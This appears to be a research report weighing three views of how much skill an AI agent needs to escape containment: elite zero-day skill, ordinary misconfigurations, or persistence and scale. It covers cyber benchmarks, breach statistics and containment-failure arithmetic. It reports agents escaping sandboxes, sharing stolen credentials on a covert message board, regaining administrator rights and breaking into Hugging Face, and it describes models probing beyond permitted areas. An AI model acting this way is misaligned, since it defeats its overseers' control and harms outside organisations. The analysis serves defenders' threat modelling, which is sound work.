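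Nobody knows a challenge's solution in advance, so its exact difficulty is unknown and Irregular predicts it before any model tries. It considers how closely security researchers have examined the code and how often they have found flaws in it, what rights the attacker starts with, how many steps a successful chain would probably need, and how strong the built-in protections are. For a phone, it starts with the most similar software it can score and adjusts for the attacker's entry point, the objective and the device's settings. Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty into four tiers (Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite) and later compares the predictions with the models' results.

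Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same version of the benchmark.

| Tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimate by Irregular that each Astra success across Irregular's tests cost about a third as much as a Sol success. But Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on the lowest three tiers, so the labels are evidently a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for an AI model. This could be because the features that make a product hard for people make less difference to a model's performance, or because Irregular's predictions are imprecise.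 Irregular warns that a single predicted score can be inaccurate and recommends judging capability across the whole suite.

The zero on Elite is also weaker evidence than it appears, because this tier has only seven challenges, according to OpenAI. If Astra had a 39% chance of solving each one, as it did on the Hard tier, it would fail all seven about 3% of the time, so the Elite challenges are probably harder for it than the Hard ones. But with a 20% chance on each, it would still fail all seven about one time in five. Astra may therefore be unable to solve challenges at this level, or it may be able to solve them occasionally.

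The 86 successes may also include attacks that use known flaws. Some FrontierCyber challenges use an old version of a product with a known vulnerability and test whether the model can turn that flaw into a working attack. Irregular doesn't say how many of Astra's successes were of this kind, but it does describe three of the zero-days that the model found and exploited.

One flaw, in the latest version of a widely used open-source database, let an attacker with network access to the server run commands with the database's own rights. Another let an app with permission to read a phone's text messages also alter or delete them. The third, in a common browser's JavaScript engine, let Astra run its own code inside the browser process. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that challenge, so a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape it.

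The database flaw is the most worrying for organisations because the attacker only has to reach the server over the network. The browser case fits the elite-skill view better, because Astra broke through one boundary of a hardened product that normally has another behind it. Irregular may have had such cases in mind when it concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets", though it does not define the phrase.

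### OpenAI's grounds for the Critical rating

OpenAI reached a more alarming conclusion about the same model, announcing in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president, told reporters that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

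Part of the evidence came from *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge. Lee and Brumley chose V8 because it is widely used and heavily hardened. For each flaw, the model receives a description, the patch that fixed it and the engine's source code. It must then use the flaw to attack a version of V8 that still contains it.

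Lee and Brumley automatically check for 16 abilities in five stages, whereas many earlier benchmarks counted a crash as a success. The model has to reach the faulty code, trigger the fault, gain controlled access to memory inside the engine's own sandbox, extend that access beyond the sandbox, and finally take control of the program and run code of its choice.

In the May 2026 results, the hard part for most models was getting from a crash to running their own code. The eight publicly available models often crashed the engine, but only one of them, GPT-5.5, ran its own code, through one flaw and only when it used OpenAI's own agent software. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, ran its own code through 18 of the 41 flaws.

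By September, OpenAI reported a score of 100% for Astra, combining five attempts at each flaw. The company suspected that the score was too high, because Astra may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled, which also worked on the old version. Remembering how to exploit old flaws would not be enough to breach a fully patched browser.

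OpenAI therefore built a newer set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's score may have dropped from 100% because it had memorized the older flaws, or because the newer ones are harder to exploit. The 39.0% score is the better guide to how Astra handles an unfamiliar flaw. During these runs, Astra also found and used two zero-days, although the benchmark had already given it flaws to exploit.

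Both benchmarks give the model a flaw at the start, so neither mainly tests the ability to find new ones. But OpenAI's expert-led tests required Astra to find and exploit new flaws in a widely used browser and in the kernel, or core, of an operating system. Astra had source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (other AI agents working on parts of the task). OpenAI's security experts watched for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. This is strong evidence against the objection raised in the spring that people were still doing the difficult thinking.

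In the browser test, Astra chained new flaws, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version of the browser that lacked some of the public release's protections. OpenAI then asked it to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. If 64 subagents ran throughout, the 41 hours would amount to about 2,600 agent-hours, more than one person works in a year.

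In the operating-system test, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a chain of several flaws, but OpenAI's system card reports that Astra found several and used one to complete the attack. If one flaw was enough, this test is weaker evidence that Astra can chain flaws, though the browser test already shows that it can.

OpenAI also ran a test directly relevant to escape, called Sandbox Bench. Its 22 challenges were inspired by software that OpenAI uses internally to run code, read files and filter outgoing traffic, and all but one of the flaws involved were zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 of the targets and Sol on one. Astra's successes included four of the five programs that run code but only one of the three traffic filters. OpenAI points out that its security also relies on containers, operating systems and hardened virtual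 machines, which an agent would still have to get past after breaking out of one of these programs.

The published evidence is narrower than the Critical rating. OpenAI's definition refers to exploits in "many" hardened systems, but its account of the expert-led tests covers one browser and one operating system. The V8 flaws and Irregular's findings widen the range somewhat. OpenAI must choose safeguards before it knows exactly how far a model's ability extends, so it can reasonably assume that success against two difficult targets will carry over to others, though someone measuring the ability should be more cautious about that assumption.

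### How both reports can be right

Socket warns against conflating OpenAI's internal successes with Irregular's results, which came from a separate evaluation. The conditions were very different.

| | Irregular's FrontierCyber | OpenAI's expert-led tests |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 226 challenges on phones, databases and other products | A browser and an operating-system kernel |
| Access | No public internet; tools and information vary by challenge | Web access, source code and research tools |
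| Effort | A fixed budget for each challenge | Up to 64 subagents, for 41 hours on the browser and up to 12 on the kernel |
| Result for Astra | New flaws in several products, but no Elite challenge solved | Working attacks on both targets |

Astra solved OpenAI's tasks but failed Irregular's hardest ones, possibly because it had more time and more subagents for OpenAI's. The Elite targets may also be harder than the browser. Or access to source code may have made the difference, in which case an agent would do worse against a product whose code is secret. Rerunning Irregular's seven Elite challenges with the resources that OpenAI allowed would be the obvious test.

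The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI applies the word to widely deployed products, and its browser attack eventually worked on the official release. Irregular seems to mean something stricter by "fully hardened". Some of its challenges require a model to start from an incoming text message and gain control of a phone, then keep that control after a restart. Breaking out of a browser is only part of an attack like that.

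OpenAI's successes are better evidence of what AI can do at its best than Irregular's failures, because one working attack demonstrates a capability that seven failures within a fixed budget don't rule out. If OpenAI's account is accurate, at least one model now has elite skill against some hardened products. The account isn't evidence of superhuman skill, since human teams won prizes for full browser exploit chains at Pwn2Own in 2024.

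Both companies have an interest in how these results are judged. OpenAI sells access to Astra, and a Critical rating advertises the model's power, although it also came with delays and restrictions on the most advanced features. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) notes that Irregular works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, and Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes the company as a "trusted partner" of the AI companies. Irregular needs their cooperation to test unreleased models, and it benefits from a benchmark whose top tier no model has solved. OpenAI has reported the browser and kernel flaws to the products' makers but is not disclosing which products are affected, so outsiders cannot yet check its most important claim.

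### A flawless product in a flawed organisation

Almost all of this evidence is about individual products, but an organisation runs many products and manages many accounts. A browser that only an elite team could break may be on the same network as a forgotten server with an old password. TrustedSec, which clearly explains why enforced controls work, also thinks that few organisations enforce them everywhere. It argues that almost nobody has "one clean wall" and that most organisations have years of overlapping products, exceptions, outdated systems and half-finished installations.

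The brokers' prices also support the objection. TrendAI argues that flaws in firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network are cheap for the access they give. An attacker who wants a company's files may be able to get in with a $100,000 firewall flaw, or a working password that may cost nothing, instead of a $5 million exploit chain that takes over the director's phone.

A step that takes elite skill to invent may take little skill to repeat. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, argues that the gap between skill and ability has been changing for decades and that AI is changing it faster. A person with a good tool can do things they could not work out for themselves. Irregular notes that a path in its Elite tier can become routine once suitable techniques and tools are available. An agent could therefore use an exploit chain that someone else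 had discovered, if it obtained the chain before vendors patched the flaws.

Defenders of the elite-skill view can answer much of this by applying it to smaller systems. To contain an agent, an AI developer only has to secure the boundary around the machines where the agent runs and the weights are stored, not make its whole company flawless. It can make that boundary small enough for its engineers to know every intended route across it. If the boundary has several independent layers, one mistake gets the agent past only one of them. Even the easiest route may then include a hard step, and an agent without elite skill would probably fail.

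This answer does not cover the outside organisations an agent might enter once it is free, most of which have no such boundary. It also depends on the people in charge of the boundary knowing what state it is in. In OpenAI's browser test, the experts worked out only after Astra had broken the first version that it lacked some of its normal protections.

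## The view that ordinary mistakes are enough

The elite-skill view is most convincing where defenders know exactly what state their systems are in. People who think ordinary mistakes are enough believe that large organisations almost never know this. They expect that some mistake among thousands of machines and accounts will let an escaping agent in without it having to find a new flaw.

Many people who investigate break-ins hold a similar view. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) blames "fundamental human and systemic failures" for the vast majority of successful intrusions. He is a vice-president at Mandiant, a Google company that organisations call in after an attack.

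### How intruders first get in

Two annual reports provide the usual evidence. The larger, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, draws on almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. It covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised person definitely obtained data. Its figures on how attackers first gained access exclude breaches that staff caused through error or misuse, leaving about 20,000.

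Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers only targeted attacks that the company itself investigated in 2025, in more than 500,000 hours of work. Its percentages are shares of the cases in which investigators could identify how the intruder got in.

| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Using stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing messages | 16% | 6% |
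| Deceiving someone in a live conversation | 6% | 11% |
| Access that another group had already gained | – | 10% |
| Compromised websites and malicious advertisements | – | 8% |
| Insiders | Excluded | 6% |
| Access through a compromised supplier | – | 5% |

A dash means Verizon has no matching category in its main breakdown. The two companies define some shared categories differently, so small gaps between the columns mean little.

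Software flaws come first in both columns, which seems to count against the view that ordinary mistakes are enough, although neither company separates zero-days from known vulnerabilities in these figures. Mandiant counts any flaw with an entry in the public catalogue, and a zero-day gets an entry once people discover it. The three flaws Mandiant saw most often, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, all started as zero-days. Kutscher also reports that attackers began exploiting flaws an estimated average of seven days before the patch came out.

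That average may not describe the typical flaw, because a few very early exploits can shift it. If attackers exploit one flaw 100 days before its patch and nine others three days after theirs, the mean is about seven days before the patch, even though nine of the ten were known vulnerabilities. The same flaw can also be exploited both before and after its patch, as in Mandiant's SAP cases. At least four groups probably exploited an SAP flaw before the company issued a patch in April 2025, and Mandiant's colleagues at Google then tracked six more groups that exploited it afterwards. The first four had to find the flaw or get it from someone who had, while the other six only needed SAP customers who had not yet installed the patch.

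Many organisations leave known flaws unpatched. CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which organisations have good reason to patch first. Verizon studied data from more than 13,000 organisations and found that they had completely patched only 26% of the listed flaws present in their systems in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to do so was 43 days. Verizon also found that four-fifths of the listed flaws that attackers were trying to exploit almost every day had been in the public catalogue since before 2024.

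In 32% of Mandiant's cases, the intruder exploited a software flaw, new or old. In another 32%, the intruder used stolen credentials, deceived someone or was an insider, which normally requires no software flaw. The remaining 36% could be either, since an intruder who buys access from another group may be relying on that group's zero-day. The figures support the claim that intruders often get in without a new flaw, but "the vast majority" is Kutscher's judgement and doesn't follow from them.

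Neither breakdown lists misconfiguration as a way in, so the argument that wrong settings matter depends on what happens after entry. Credential abuse was the first step in 13% of Verizon's cases but occurred at some stage in 39%. Verizon also reviewed 157 methods in MITRE's catalogue for gaining extra rights or stealing credentials. Tighter permissions would help against about 65% of them, and patching against only about 10%. These percentages count every method equally, although some are much more common than others.

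Better evidence comes from maps of how permissions connect. An intruder may be able to use one of an account's permissions to give it another, and so on up to an administrator's rights. Verizon reports that in 16% of the organisations mapped, an intruder with an ordinary account would have at least about an 80% chance of taking over a key administrative account or system. For those organisations, almost all the difficulty is in getting the first account.

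Criminals who use AI also seem to rely mostly on old methods. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 users it had acted against for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. The median technique they asked about was already used by 55 known malicious programs or attack tools, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by at most one. But Anthropic sorted the requests into MITRE's existing categories, so an entirely new technique could not have been recorded as new.

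### Two breaches, step by step

Statistics don't show how much of an intrusion depended on a mistake and how much on skill. Investigators have described two well-known breaches in enough detail to separate the role of mistakes from that of skill, at least partly.

In 2023 a group that investigators link to China read email stored on Microsoft's cloud service at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, published its findings in 2024. The intruders had obtained a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems used to certify users' identities. With it they could forge the digital passes that give users access to their mailboxes, so they didn't need passwords.

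Nobody has established how they got the key. Microsoft first suggested that the key had leaked in the record of a crashed program, but later said it had found no such record containing the key. Getting the key could have taken great skill or very little.

The key should also have stopped working by then, but an existing mistake had left it valid. Microsoft created it in 2016 and meant to retire it in 2021. The company replaced keys of this type by hand, but had stopped doing so after the process contributed to a major outage. It also had no alarm for keys that were too old.

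The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but it opened a government department's mail because of a flaw in how Microsoft's mail service checked the passes. Microsoft didn't know about the flaw, which makes it a zero-day, and someone had to understand the company's login systems well to see that a consumer key would work there. The Board's conclusion that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred" is a judgement about Microsoft's errors, and the intruders may still have been very skilled.

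Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, is a simpler case. In May 2021 criminals encrypted part of its business network and demanded a ransom. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told a Senate committee that the criminals had logged in through an old remote-access account that the company did not intend to be in use. The account required a password but no second proof of identity. Blount said the password was complicated, so the criminals probably didn't guess it. Mandiant's investigators found the password in a collection of leaked passwords, but could not confirm that the criminals had got it from there.

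The criminals did not need a new flaw to get in. They did not have to write their ransomware either, because the group behind it, DarkSide, supplied it to others for a share of the proceeds. Public accounts give much less detail about how they moved through the network between logging in and encrypting it, so that stage may have taken more skill. Colonial itself shut down the pipeline as a precaution, so the fuel shortages that followed are not evidence that the criminals could have reached the pipeline's controls.

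Colonial was a large company with money to spend on security, but an account like that means it was not hardened as this report uses the term. The Microsoft case better shows what it takes to breach a strong defender. One mistake removed a barrier that should have stopped the intruders, but they still needed a new flaw to get past the next one.

### What breach statistics leave out

Breach statistics include only organisations that attackers got into. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, explains that a case enters the data only if the attack succeeded, someone noticed it, and a contributor had access to the details.

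Suppose there are 1,000 organisations, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 are hardened. Over a year, intruders breach some of each.

| | Ordinary | Hardened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Breached through a mistake | 285 | 1 | 286 |
| Breached through a zero-day | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| Not breached | 600 | 96 | 696 |

Of the 304 breaches, 94% began with a mistake, but this does not show that mistakes are enough to breach any organisation. Ordinary organisations account for nearly all the breaches, so the 94% mostly reflects how they were breached. Only one hardened organisation in a hundred was breached through a mistake, and three of the four breaches of hardened organisations took a zero-day.

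The same table doesn't show that hardening works, though. Intruders may have seriously tried to breach only five of the hardened organisations and got into four, and the breach report would look the same. To judge whether hardening works, we would need to know how many determined attempts failed, and nobody collects that number for the world's organisations.

Skilled intruders are also harder to notice, which further inflates the share of breaches attributed to mistakes. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, but for 122 days where the motive was espionage. Kutscher describes one piece of espionage malware that stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. By the time investigators arrive, the evidence of how the intruder got in may be gone, and Mandiant's percentages exclude cases where the entry method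 is unknown.

Intruders' choices also affect the statistics. A criminal who has a zero-day has no reason to use it on a company whose password is for sale. The statistics therefore show the easiest route that worked. This helps estimate the skill needed to breach an ordinary organisation, but it doesn't show what the same intruders would have done if that route had been closed.

### AISI's search of its own cloud

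One way to avoid the selection effect is to choose a defended system first and then check whether it has a way in. AISI did this with its own research platform, in the exercise where its staff found the five-step path to other users' data. Over two weeks, they compared ways of using AI to find mistakes and tried several advanced models, which AISI doesn't name.

The models searched a staging copy that held no real data, but its settings matched the live platform closely enough that the findings applied to both. In AISI's scenario, the attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and aimed to gain extra permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

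The staff tried three methods. In the first, a commercial programming agent read the platform's source code and reported possible weaknesses. In the second, a model worked alone inside the staging copy and tried to reach information that an ordinary researcher should not see. In the third, a security researcher directed a model, approved every action before it ran and followed up the best leads by hand.

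Reading the code produced the most reports of serious weaknesses, but many were wrong or exaggerated. Some described deliberate trade-offs by AISI's engineers, and others described problems that another part of the system already prevented. This method was the easiest to start, but it took the most human effort overall because the most experienced engineers had to spend so much time sorting the reports.

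The two methods that worked on the running system were more reliable. Both found the misconfiguration behind the five-step path, which an intruder could exploit without any other user clicking on or approving anything. The models also found excessive permissions, mistakes in access control and weaknesses in the software supply chain. Model time for the whole project cost less than £1,000.

AISI doesn't publish the five steps, but an invented case at Ostrey Pumps shows how such a path can form. The clerk's account can edit files in a shared folder, including one that contains instructions for a nightly maintenance job. For convenience, whoever set up the job ran it under an account that can reset passwords, including that of an engineer with access to the designs. A reviewer might reasonably approve each of these permissions on its own, because the danger comes from their combination. Checking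 every combination is hard, since a system with 1,000 permissions has nearly half a million pairs and vastly more chains of five.

The study is good evidence that a competent organisation can have a serious misconfiguration without knowing it. AISI employs security specialists, and a known breach was not the reason its platform was studied. But AISI is a single organisation that chose to publish its result, and others may have run the same exercise and found little. The test also started from a researcher's account, so it does not measure how hard it would be for an outsider to gain that access.

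### Finding a mistake can take skill

AISI's result also shows that "ordinary mistakes" can be hard to find. The error was of an ordinary kind, but AISI's engineers had missed it, and an attacker who could only work through a checklist of common errors would probably have missed it too.

The differences between the models give a rough idea of the skill needed. Every model that AISI tried found something worth fixing, but only the most capable ones chained several flaws together to reach data they should not have had access to. The view is right that an agent can get a long way without discovering new software flaws, but that doesn't mean a mediocre agent can. Against a careful organisation, the agent may need to be good at understanding a large, unfamiliar system and noticing which small permissions can be combined to gain more access.

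Finding mistakes in an organisation's accounts and permissions is a different ability from finding a flaw in a browser. A browser is hard to attack because specialists have spent years removing its flaws, and the same product often runs on billions of devices. An organisation's setup is unique to it, and perhaps a handful of people have ever studied it as a whole. A model that can read thousands of settings without becoming less thorough has an advantage there that it doesn't have over the engineers who defend a browser.

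AISI's false reports suggest one limit on this advantage. AISI's engineers could say which reported weaknesses were real, but an escaping agent would have nobody to ask, so it would have to test its guesses on the live system. That takes time and may attract attention.

### Hardened only at times

Defenders of the elite-skill view can say that these organisations had all failed to harden their systems properly. Microsoft should have retired the key, Colonial should have closed the account, and AISI should have separated its users better. If they had, an intruder would have needed to find more new flaws.

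The usual reply is that hardening a system once does not keep it secure. Its settings gradually move away from what its owners intended, a process called configuration drift. For example, an administrator opens a connection to fix an urgent fault and forgets to close it, or an employee changes jobs and keeps the old permissions. Colonial's account was a leftover of this kind. Microsoft's key stayed in use because the company had suspended a safe practice that had caused trouble. Depending on its timing, a review might have approved both systems.

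A system can also become weaker without anyone changing it, because researchers and attackers keep discovering flaws in fully patched software. The median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 flaws from CISA's list to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. A week after detection, between 60% and 70% of the affected installations were still unpatched, and Verizon found that this share hardly changed with the year or the organisation's maturity. Many of those installations were probably on machines that an outsider couldn't reach, so the figure doesn't measure an attacker's chance of getting in.

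Verizon's data from inside the cloud systems of companies that supply other organisations shows that these suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions found there. Half of the problems with multi-factor authentication were gone within about a month, probably because a missing second login check is easy to see, while deciding whether a permission is excessive requires knowing what the person or program needs.

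The time taken to repair mistakes strongly affects how often a system is open to attack. In a simple model, usable openings appear at random, *r* times a year on average, and each lasts *d* years on average. At least one is then open for a share 1 − e^(−*rd*) of the time. With one opening a year that lasts 43 days, the system is open about 11% of the time. If each opening lasts eight months, the figure is about 49%, even though the staff make no more mistakes. An agent that can wait or come back later may need no more skill than one that happens to arrive while an opening exists.

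In the model, every opening is a complete way in, which is too pessimistic for a system with several independent barriers. If two barriers are each open 11% of the time, independently of each other, both are open at once about 1% of the time. Drift therefore weakens the small, layered boundary that an AI developer can build around its models much less than it weakens a company network, as long as one careless change can't open several layers at once.

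Developers can also check live settings automatically and reverse any unapproved change. This corrects drift from the intended design but not errors in the design itself. AISI had defined its platform in code, which makes settings easier to reproduce and review. The misconfiguration was in both the live version and the staging copy, so an automatic check of the platform against that code would have found nothing wrong.

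## The view that persistence and scale matter more than peak skill

The misconfiguration on AISI's platform lasted because nobody had checked the right combination of permissions. People who look for such mistakes get tired and have other work to do, while many copies of an AI agent can keep searching at once and share what they find. On the third view, this persistence and scale are enough for an agent with the skill of an ordinary professional to eventually breach well-defended infrastructure.

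OpenAI came close to this view in its August 2026 technical report on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. It warned that a group of agents may find and abuse a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfectly configured environment, and it advised defenders to stop assuming that attackers have the limited attention of humans. OpenAI had some reason to stress how formidable the agents were, since its own controls had failed to contain them. It also gave no estimate of how often a group would find such a mistake. The agents exploited zero-days as well, so the incident is weak evidence of what ordinary skill can do.

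### Many possible openings

Suppose Ostrey Pumps has *n* accounts, devices and settings that an intruder could try, and each one independently gives the intruder a way in with probability *p*. As with repeated attempts, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If there are 2,000 of these points and the probability *p* of an opening at each is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one opening is about 86%. A company could therefore get 99.9% of its settings right and still probably have an opening. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *p* across real networks.

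The value of *p* depends on the intruder as well as the company, because a weak point is useful only to someone who can exploit it. Suppose a human expert has twice the agent's chance at each point but only has time to check 200. The expert gets in about 33% of the time, while the less skilled agent gets in 86% of the time because it checks all 2,000.

The result is sensitive to *p*. If Ostrey makes a tenth as many mistakes, the agent's chance of finding an opening falls from 86% to 18%. The result also depends on the mistakes being independent, which they often aren't. Suppose Ostrey sets up its 2,000 points from 20 templates, each copied 100 times, and a template is either faulty in every copy or in none. If each template has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault, the agent finds an opening only about 2% of the time. The average number of openings is still two, but they come in batches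 of 100. A persistent agent is therefore less likely to find an opening in a uniform network, although a single fault in a template does much more damage.

### Keeping progress between attempts

A single opening is enough only if it leads all the way to the goal, and a careful defender puts several barriers in the way. Suppose there are three independent barriers, and an agent gets past each of them on 5% of its tries. If every try starts from the outside, the agent has to pass all three in a row, which takes 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 tries on average. If the agent can keep its progress and continue from behind each barrier it has passed, it needs about 20 tries per barrier, or about 60 in total.

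The gap widens quickly as the defender adds barriers, up to the eight that RAND calls for at SL5. An agent would probably get past real SL5 barriers in far fewer than 5% of its attempts, so the figures here only illustrate how the two cases diverge.

| Independent barriers | Average tries if each starts afresh | Average tries if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 40 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 60 |
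| 4 | 160,000 | 80 |
| 8 | 25.6 billion | 160 |

An agent keeps its progress if it has a foothold, meaning access that will still work on the next try, such as a valid password or an account it has created. If agents share footholds, one can pass the first barrier and another the second. The defender multiplies the chances of passing each barrier, which assumes that a single attempt must pass them all. With shared footholds, no single attempt has to, so the total effort is only the sum of the effort for each barrier.

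In OpenAI's research environment, agents could build on the work of earlier runs, though no one had intended this. OpenAI gave each run its own isolated container, so a failed agent should have left nothing behind for the next. But many runs got software packages from the same server with the same credential, and agents used that server to leave messages for one another. On 10 July, one agent posted 14 Hugging Face credentials it had found in public, making them available to later runs. On 19 July, agents from a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server's storage, and used it to regain administrator rights.

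RAND saw something similar in its own tests, where one AI model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made. RAND warns that agents may exploit a system faster and more cheaply if its owners have only partly cleaned up after an earlier attack. To make intruders start over, a defender has to revoke every stolen password, remove every account the intruders created and fix the flaw that let them in. If the flaw remains, an agent that has read about it can get past the first barrier almost immediately.

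The figure of 8,000 also holds only if no single flaw opens all three barriers. If one does, and the agent has a 1% chance of finding it on each try, the agent needs only about 100 tries, even if it starts over each time. OpenAI therefore recommends several overlapping but independent controls, with extra protection for the systems that run them.

### What a larger computing budget buys

An AI agent uses more computing the longer it persists. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI measured how much that extra computing helps. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI varied how many tokens the models could use. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and counting them gives a rough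 measure of computing.

Each tenfold increase in the token budget added about the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this gain.

If each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of steps, later steps require far more tokens than early ones. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 9.8 steps of the corporate attack with 10 million tokens. If it gained the full 59% from a tenfold increase, it would average about 15.6 steps with 100 million tokens. At 5.8 more steps per tenfold increase, it would need roughly 68 billion tokens to average all 32 steps, or nearly 700 times the larger budget. This extrapolates far beyond anything AISI tested, and later steps may be harder than early ones. AISI's best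 single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours needed for the full attack.

Better models increased progress more than extra computing did. GPT-4o, released in August 2024, averaged 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens. Over the next eighteen months, newer models raised that average almost sixfold with the same number of tokens, while ten times as much computing increased progress by a factor of 1.6 at most. On the industrial system, the most recent of the seven models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps out of 7. AISI later reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's previously unsolved Cooling Tower range in 3 of 10 attempts.

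Better models also gain more from extra computing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit on computing lets agents solve harder tasks. The study used seven benchmarks, and success rates rose by up to 25%, with notable gains on cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Newer models benefited disproportionately. If volume could substitute for skill, weaker models should have gained the most.

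These results make a model's failure on a test less reassuring. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. According to METR (2026), a raw score is enough if spending more hardly changes it, but a measure of ability has to take spending into account if spending more brings high returns. A model that fails with 10 million tokens might succeed with 100 million, and an attacker may be willing to pay for them.

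An attempt costs little compared with the budgets of RAND's attackers. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At $168 each, a single professional with RAND's OC2 budget of $10,000 could pay for 59 runs, and an OC3 group with $1 million could pay for almost 6,000.

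If each try against Ostrey's three barriers cost the same, 8,000 tries from scratch would cost about $1.3 million, while 60 tries that kept earlier progress would cost about $10,000. Sharing footholds would then lower the price of the attack from above an OC3 budget to roughly an OC2 budget. Time would hardly be an obstacle either, since 8,000 runs of 15.4 hours would take one agent 14 years but a thousand copies only about five days, assuming nobody noticed them. These prices cover only the use of the model, and they come from a very capable model that completed the task. A weaker agent's tries could cost more, because it may use up its whole budget on every failure.

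### Hard tasks and probing

Persistence also affects where agents look. At the time of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. In OpenAI's evaluations, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, despite many attempts, and the test's creators believe that some tasks may be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

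This suggests that agents mostly looked for a way around a task when they couldn't solve it directly. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and some had far more reasoning time than its public products allow. This may be partly because an agent that works for longer has more chances to come across the board. The reason makes little difference to a defender, because either way an agent can probe more of its surroundings in a longer run.

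An episode from May shows that agents can persist as a group even if each of them gives up. During training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, but the agent had no internet access. On 8 May it tried to reach the internet by exploiting the package server, and failed. By 26 May other agents had got through with the same kind of flaw, partly because of information they had exchanged on the board, without any one agent having to work on the problem for all eighteen days.

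OpenAI's training probably encouraged this behaviour, because agents that completed a task by unintended means sometimes still earned a reward. During part of its training, the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in increasingly probed outside the permitted area. OpenAI had trained this model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. It is similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the break-in. The comparison only weakly supports the view that persistence matters, because OpenAI had also trained the model for other abilities, and it may simply have been better at hacking.

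A model's tendency to probe also depends heavily on how a developer runs it, so an agent that can search everywhere won't necessarily do so. OpenAI later tested how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions.

### Where more attempts add nothing

More tries help only if an agent has some chance of passing a barrier, and an average success rate doesn't show whether it does. Suppose two agents each pass 5% of barriers on a single try. The first has a 5% chance at every barrier, while the second always passes one barrier in twenty and never passes the rest. After 100 independent tries at each barrier, the first agent would on average have passed more than 99% of them, and the second would still have passed 5%.

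Evaluators can tell the two agents apart by measuring the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* separate runs, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* calls pass@k. If the share keeps rising with *k*, more attempts are worth running. If it levels off, the model probably can't solve the remaining tasks. The 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks may be of this kind, although some could be impossible for any attacker.

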